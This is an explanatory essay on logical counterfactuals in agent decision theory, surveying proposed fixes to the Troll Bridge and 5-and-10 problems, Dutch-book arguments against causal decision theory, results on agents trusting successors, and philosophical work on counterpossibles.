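An agent that compares its options has to work out what would follow from actions it doesn't take, which Oesterheld's program never has to do. The proof-based agent at the bridge concludes that crossing would certainly cause an explosion. Some people think this conclusion is correct. Others have proposed changing what the agent supposes when it considers an action, or how closely its choices follow its proofs. A change that gets the agent across the bridge might make it miss the ten-dollar bill or the million in Newcomb's problem, so each proposal has to work on those problems too.

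### Is the agent right to stay off?

In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, one reader found the agent's reasoning sane when put in plainer terms. For the agent that tests crossing first, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent crosses. Then it has proved that crossing yields 10.
2. PA can verify that this test succeeded, so PA proves that the agent crosses and that U() is 10.
3. By the code of U(), crossing pays 10 only if PA is consistent. So PA proves its own consistency.
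4. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.

Line 4 is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as stated in *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians. The agent could also cross after proving that crossing yields 0, but crossing never yields 0, so that proof would also lead to a contradiction.

Unlike Demski's proof, this one doesn't start by supposing that PA has already proved crossing to be bad, so it is harder to accuse the agent of circular reasoning when it refuses to cross.

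Demski replied that a chess player has to work out what a queen sacrifice leads to before concluding that only a bad player would make it. The reader answered that a player's skill may vary from day to day, so someone who has just made several poor moves should be wary of moves that look especially good to poor players. Demski conceded that if there is an independent reason to think a move foolish, it makes sense to expect more foolish moves after it. He still objected to judging a move without such a reason, where the move is considered bad because blunders will follow, and blunders are expected because the move is bad.

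The reader also tried Demski's principle on a different bridge, which is safe if and only if there is a proof that it is safe. An agent might reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe. This also infers something about the agent's reasoning from its action. The inference seems harmless, but the agent doesn't need it, because by Löb's theorem PA proves this bridge safe without any mention of crossing. The next suggestion was a bridge that is safe if and only if the agent decides to cross. As a material conditional, however, this is true of every unsafe bridge that the agent won't cross, so it gives no reason to cross.

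Another commenter defended the agent's apparent belief that it controls whether PA is consistent. The commenter argued that PA would also be inconsistent if a ball both stopped and kept rolling, so in that sense its consistency depends on the ball too. Demski answered that PA proves that no ball does both, so an agent that reasons in PA can be sure that the world contains no contradictions while remaining unsure about PA. He found it absurd to be certain of an explosion when the only reason for the certainty is, in some sense, the certainty itself, though he didn't think it absurd that an agent could affect the consistency of PA by doing what PA had ruled out.

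The defence is convincing for the proof-based agent, which would never cross without a guarantee. That agent also loses nothing elsewhere, since it still gets the ten and the million. But the defence doesn't justify the evidential agent's choice to give up a likely 10 to avoid losing 0.000001. Demski allows that the problem may be too hard to solve, in which case agents will remain vulnerable to it. He uses the bridge to test theories of counterfactuals and doesn't expect agents to meet real trolls.

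### Replacing the agent's program

Eisenstat remarked in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* that logic had no good analogue of cutting arrows in a causal graph. One forum proposal offers a candidate by giving the universe program U an input, so that U(X) is the payoff when program X is the agent. To evaluate an action, the agent considers a copy of itself modified to return that action in the present situation, then looks for proofs about the copy's payoff under U.

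In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent compares U(copy that returns 5) with U(copy that returns 10). Both values have short proofs. A proof that the original agent won't take the ten doesn't change them, because the copy that returns 10 is a different program and returns 10 regardless. The Löbian proof therefore fails, and the agent takes the ten without needing a chicken rule.

The definitions imply that the proposal also improves the reasoning at the bridge. The copy that crosses gets 10 if PA is consistent and −10 otherwise, and PA can't prove either result. An agent that reasons in PA still stays off the bridge, but now it does so because it can't prove that crossing is safe. If it adds the axiom that PA is consistent, it proves that the copy gets 10, and it crosses.

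In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on how the universe program is written. If U(X) runs X once for the prediction and once for the choice, the modified copy appears in both places and the agent takes one box. If the predictor instead stores its own copy of the agent's original code, the modification changes only the choice, so the prediction stays fixed and the agent takes both boxes. Nesov had wanted agents to find such dependences themselves.

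A reader raised essentially this objection, noting that the operation is a causal intervention and might fail on other problems that proof-based choice was meant to solve. The proposal's author had only wanted a way to handle the easiest decisions, and acknowledged another drawback. Some programs, such as PrudentBot, cooperate only if the opponent's cooperation depends on theirs, so they defect against a program that always cooperates. The agent evaluates cooperation by considering what would happen if such a program took its place, so it expects PrudentBot to defect and defects too.

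### Threatening to do the impossible

A proposal from 2023 keeps the material conditional and the original agent, but has the agent threaten to do the impossible. For each action a, the agent goes through the proofs in PA in order of length:

- If it finds a proof that A() is not a, it returns a at once.
- Otherwise, it stops at the first length that contains a proof of "A()=a implies U()=u" for some u, notes u, and moves on to the next action.

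At the end, the agent returns the action with the highest utility it has noted. If the shortest proof of a utility for action a has length n, PA has no proof of length n or less that the agent won't take a, because the agent would respond to such a proof by taking a.

Nesov pointed out that this was the chicken rule, and the author added a note saying so. But unlike the halting-oracle agent, the proposed agent needs no oracle. It also seems to improve on Nesov's 2012 version, in which the programmer had to know how long the natural proofs might be, whereas this agent just searches until it finds a value.

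That advantage is smaller than it looks. Suppose the natural proof that the ten-dollar bill yields 10 is very long, because a long computation runs before the payout, and a spurious proof that it yields 0 is short. Together the two proofs refute taking the ten, but the refutation is longer than the natural proof, and the agent has already stopped at the spurious proof. The author suggests searching a little further, say another 100 steps, after finding a value. This works only if the extra search covers both the natural proof and the refutation, so someone again has to know how long they are.

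With short natural proofs, the agent takes the ten in the five-and-ten problem, and it takes one box in Newcomb's problem if PA can prove that the prediction matches the choice. It fails the Troll Bridge problem, as other agents with a chicken rule do, by much the same Löbian argument.

### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Both proposals accept that there is something to find out about actions the agent won't take. In 2020 Jessica Taylor, who had worked on decision theory at MIRI, questioned this with the example of a robot that learns its source code is A, believes it can choose between X and Y, and chooses X. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X. If it still believes it could have chosen Y, that belief seems to require a world in which A returns Y, and no such world is coherent.

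Taylor's first alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before choosing, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can use material conditionals such as "if I take X, the result is u". Once it has chosen X, it knows its action, and every conditional that starts "if I take Y" is vacuously true. This describes the proof-based agent well, but it makes the agent's choice hard for anyone else to judge, because an observer who has already worked out what the agent does can't use the conditionals that the agent used.

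The view doesn't change what the agent does. The agent can still find a spurious proof and take the five if it has no chicken rule. With the rule, it takes the ten, and takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but doesn't cross the bridge in Troll Bridge. Taylor agreed that the view probably needs a chicken rule and that Troll Bridge is a problem for the view.

Her second alternative is that the robot's source code depends on its policy. If the robot had chosen Y after seeing code A, its code would have been B and it wouldn't have seen A, so there is no need to imagine A returning Y. In the 5-and-10 problem, a spurious proof has to use the fact that this code returns 5. An agent that took the ten would have different code, so the proof doesn't apply to it, and Taylor concluded that the chicken rule is unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent's code were different, the predictor would also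 have read different code, which favours taking one box.

Demski objected that a world in which the agent has different code may differ in other ways too. If an agent has turned left many times and always received 10, then to evaluate turning right, it has to imagine being a program that turns right despite this experience. Perhaps such programs mostly exist in worlds where turning right pays 100. Demski imagined a series of programs with built-in exceptions, where the Nth program turns right whenever right turns make up at most 1/N of its turns so far. If a tenth of these programs exist in unusually rich worlds, one of the first ten or so probably does. Each time the agent's share of right turns falls below about 10%, it has a reason to imitate that program, so it may never learn to turn left consistently.

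Taylor replied that the alternative, logical counterfactuals, is stranger. When a program built to maximize some quantity makes a plainly inferior choice, one can suppose that the choice was best after all, that the program maximizes something else, or that it isn't a maximizer. Logical counterfactuals require the first explanation, which she found the hardest to imagine. She also expected her approach to have much in common with EDT. In the bridge problem, the result depends on how the agent imagines its code being different. If it imagines adding a special exception that makes it cross, a troll can treat that as a dumb reason for crossing. Taylor presented the idea as a direction for work, not a finished theory, and much remains to be specified, as the bridge problem shows.

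### A bet against causal agents

An agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT) crosses the bridge, but Demski argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones. Otherwise someone can make a Dutch book against it, a set of bets that the agent accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss.

A small version of Newcomb's problem shows how this works. The transparent box holds $1, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. A causal agent hasn't yet worked out its choice and gives each option a probability of one half. Given that it takes both boxes, it expects $1. But by its causal calculation, taking both is worth $1 + 0.5 × $10 = $6. A bookmaker offers the agent a contract that applies only if it takes both boxes and pays $3.50 minus whatever was in them.

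1. Before choosing, the agent values the contract at 0.5 × (3.50 − 1) = $1.25, so it buys it for 20 cents.
2. While choosing, it evaluates taking both boxes causally. The contract now seems worth 3.50 − 6 = −$2.50 if it takes both boxes, and nothing if it takes one.
3. It therefore sells the contract back for 10 cents, whichever choice it makes, and has lost 10 cents for nothing.

The argument requires the agent to give the action a positive probability. An agent certain of taking both boxes expects $1 from doing so on either calculation, so the bookmaker has nothing to exploit. One reader asked where the uncertainty comes from. If it comes from forced exploration, the agent sells the contract only when its intended choice goes through and keeps it in the exploratory rounds, which may be the ones that make the contract valuable. Demski granted that this agent doesn't lose money, but said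 that selling would still be the right choice under CDT at the moment of acting.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make an argument of this kind in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. They describe a scenario in which a causal agent loses money on average from a single choice, and an extension in which the agent is certain to lose money. In the single-choice scenario, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would leave, and she is right 75% of the time. A box the buyer takes therefore contains 75 cents on average. But at least one box always contains $3, so a causal buyer gives one of them a probability of at least one half of containing $3, values it at $1.50 or more, and buys a box.

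Demski's conclusion also extends to cases where conditioning looks wrong. Suppose a left path is worth 0, a right path −10, and a strike by a cosmic ray, which would send the agent right, −1,000. Given that it goes right, the agent expects −1,010, because a strike is almost the only thing that would take it there. Demski constructed bets on which a causal agent loses nine tenths of a millionth of a unit, and concluded that its estimates should match the conditional expectations in this case too. But −1,010 is hard to accept as the value of *choosing* the right path. An agent struck by a cosmic ray may also be unable to sell back its bet, which weakens the claim that it loses whatever happens.

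### Counterfactuals that match beliefs only in fact

If counterfactual expectations must equal conditional ones, it seems the agent has to stay off the bridge. Demski proposes avoiding this by requiring the two to agree in the actual situation, but not within every supposition. The agent then has to store its counterfactual expectations separately instead of calculating them from its conditional beliefs.

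Suppose both kinds of expectation start at 10 for crossing and 0 for staying off. Let B again be the sentence that crossing leads to −10.

1. Suppose PA proves B. The conditional expectation of crossing then falls to −10.
2. The counterfactual expectation doesn't have to follow, so it can stay at 10, and the agent still crosses.
3. It has crossed because crossing looked good, so the troll has no reason to act, and the agent gets 10.
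4. A proof of B would therefore not make B true. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and the argument gives no proof of B.

Without such a proof, the conditional expectation stays at 10. The two expectations differ only under a false supposition, and the bookmaker never gets a chance to exploit the difference.

This example assumes that the two kinds of expectation agree. Demski wanted a learning process that would make them agree, and Newcomb's problem shows why this is difficult. Suppose an agent plays the $10 version repeatedly and takes one box with probability p. A causal hypothesis values one box at 10p and both boxes at 1 + 10p. A rival hypothesis values them at 10 and 1. The rival correctly predicts the payoff of whichever action the agent takes. But after the agent takes one box and gets $10, the causal hypothesis implies that it would have got $11 by taking both. If that hypothesis dominates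 the market from which the agent takes its beliefs, anyone who bet that taking both would have paid $1 loses the bet, although no experiment has shown them wrong. The causal hypothesis may therefore survive forever.

Refunding every bet about an action that the agent doesn't take would prevent this. The rival would then win money each time, and the agent would learn to take one box. The same method should let an agent learn the value of each bill in the 5-and-10 problem by trying both. But once PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion, an ordinary conditional bet on a safe crossing can't pay out, so its price drops to zero. Demski therefore needs conditional bets whose prices aren't forced down by such proofs, which means giving up the usual formula for conditional probability even where it is well defined. He expects this version to still need a chicken rule. He thinks the agent could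 still cross the bridge, because it might have crossed for a good reason, namely that the price of the bet favoured crossing.

One commenter found it strange for an agent to expect more than −10 from crossing when PA proves that crossing yields −10. Demski answered that he was making exactly this sacrifice, and that any solution seems to need something like it. Another commenter doubted that a fixed belief in the value of 10 would be reasonable. The agent needs a way to correct its counterfactuals, and a new troll might punish it if *that* method is inconsistent. Demski hoped that a guarantee of learning would exclude such trolls, because at the bridge the agent never gathers the experience that would correct it. He had stated the properties he wanted but had not constructed a theory with them.

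### Loosening the tie between belief and proof

*Passing Troll Bridge* gets the agent across the bridge more simply, with a market in which a proof doesn't immediately determine the agent's beliefs. This change should matter less in the other two problems, because the agent can still learn from the payoffs of its actions.

Demski worries that better beliefs would make the agent refuse to cross. Raising the price of a proved sentence to $1 sooner does improve the agent's beliefs, because any lower price offers a trader free money. His own proposal loosens the agent's counterfactuals instead of its beliefs, so that the agent can believe every proof it sees without basing its choice on it. He suggests that this might be a more principled reason for looseness.

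A reader of a later discussion thought that some looseness in following proofs is unavoidable, since even an agent that intends to follow them exactly should expect occasional accidents. This helps against the original troll, because if the agent may cross due to a hardware fault, crossing no longer proves that PA is inconsistent. But the argument returns if the troll also punishes accidental crossings, as it did for agents that explore at random.

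### Agents that trust their successors

One might hope that an agent with a faulty method of choosing would notice and replace it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent would want to leave its later decisions alone. They say that a property "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it over time. Löb's theorem had made it difficult to prove that properties tile for agents that act on proofs. Before approving a successor that acts on its own proofs, such an agent would want to know that whatever the successor proves is true, but a theory can't in general establish this about itself. Probabilistic agents don't need that guarantee to approve a successor.

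The paper gives mathematical sketches of both versions of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, and UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy.

Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Any policy that includes self-rewriting has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without it, and they assume that policies with the same behaviour have the same expected utility.

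UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. In the paper's example, an agent presses a red or a green button in each of two rounds. It loses its memory between rounds but is told which round it is in. Green both times pays $10, red both times pays $5, and one of each pays nothing. If the agent expects to press red in the other round, it presses red in this one too. Such an agent might prefer to be a UDT 1.1 agent, so the theorems for UDT 1.0 assume that problems of this kind don't arise.

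The most realistic of the theorems covers an agent that knows its rule for choosing but not what the rule will select. Each rewrite may change only one response. The agent must also estimate the value of its best future action at least as highly as it would if it already knew the action. The authors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they consider the assumption rather strong.

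These results don't give an agent a reason to cross the bridge. The paper motivates its fairness assumption with the idea that a problem shouldn't punish an agent for how it thinks, but the troll does exactly that. The formal assumption is weaker, and a single choice at the bridge can satisfy it if the agent can't rewrite itself. Even if it can, an agent convinced that crossing leads to −10 will expect the same result from rewriting itself to cross, and will trust its successor not to cross. The theorems show when an agent would endorse its own later choices, but those choices could all rest on the same mistake.

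### Impossible antecedents in philosophy

Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible. On the orthodox view, shared by Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, all counterpossibles are true, because no possible world makes the antecedent true and the consequent false. If the agent's code returns "stay", then "if it returned 'cross', it would get 10" and "if it returned 'cross', it would get −10" are both true. Such conditionals can't help the agent choose an action, which is the same problem that explosion causes.

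Jenny's *Counterpossibles in Science* (2018) argues against the orthodoxy with examples from the theory of computation. No program can decide which sentences of first-order logic are valid. Still, it is true that if one could, another program could solve the halting problem, and false that if one could, another could decide every truth of arithmetic. Mathematicians make these judgements by a definite rule. They imagine a computer with an oracle for validity and prove what it could and couldn't compute.

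This rule covers suppositions about which problems are solvable. It doesn't help with the supposition that A() returns "cross", because any computer can produce that one word without an oracle, and relative computability doesn't distinguish a world where the bridge stands from one where it explodes. Other philosophers add impossible worlds to Lewis's possible ones and look for the most similar world in which the antecedent holds. That avoids making every counterpossible true, but an agent would still need to know which impossible worlds are most similar to ours. If the answer comes from intuitions about each problem, the agent can't learn anything new from the theory.

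Two other approaches come closer to what a deterministic agent needs. Gallow's *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022) offers a theory on which, if you had chosen differently, the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe would still have been the same. This could help CDT with bets on deterministic laws. But when a program's output follows from arithmetic alone, the agent also has to know which mathematical facts to hold fixed. Więckowski's *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference* (2025) starts from rules of proof instead of possible worlds, and its rules treat factual assumptions differently from non-factual ones. An agent at the bridge could use such a distinction to block the inference from "I cross" to "my search succeeded". Someone would still have to decide to block this inference but allow the one from "I take one box" to "the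 predictor's copy takes one box".

Functional decision theory has the same gap, as Levinstein and Soares acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theory of learning agents that are part of their environment, fills the gap by assumption. Game theory usually assumes that the other players' policies stay the same when one player deviates. In this theory, the modeller instead specifies how the policies depend on one another, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Under the same approach, an agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem if the modeller specified that the prediction depends on the agent's choice, and it would cross the bridge safely if the modeller specified that the consistency of PA does not depend on the agent's choice.
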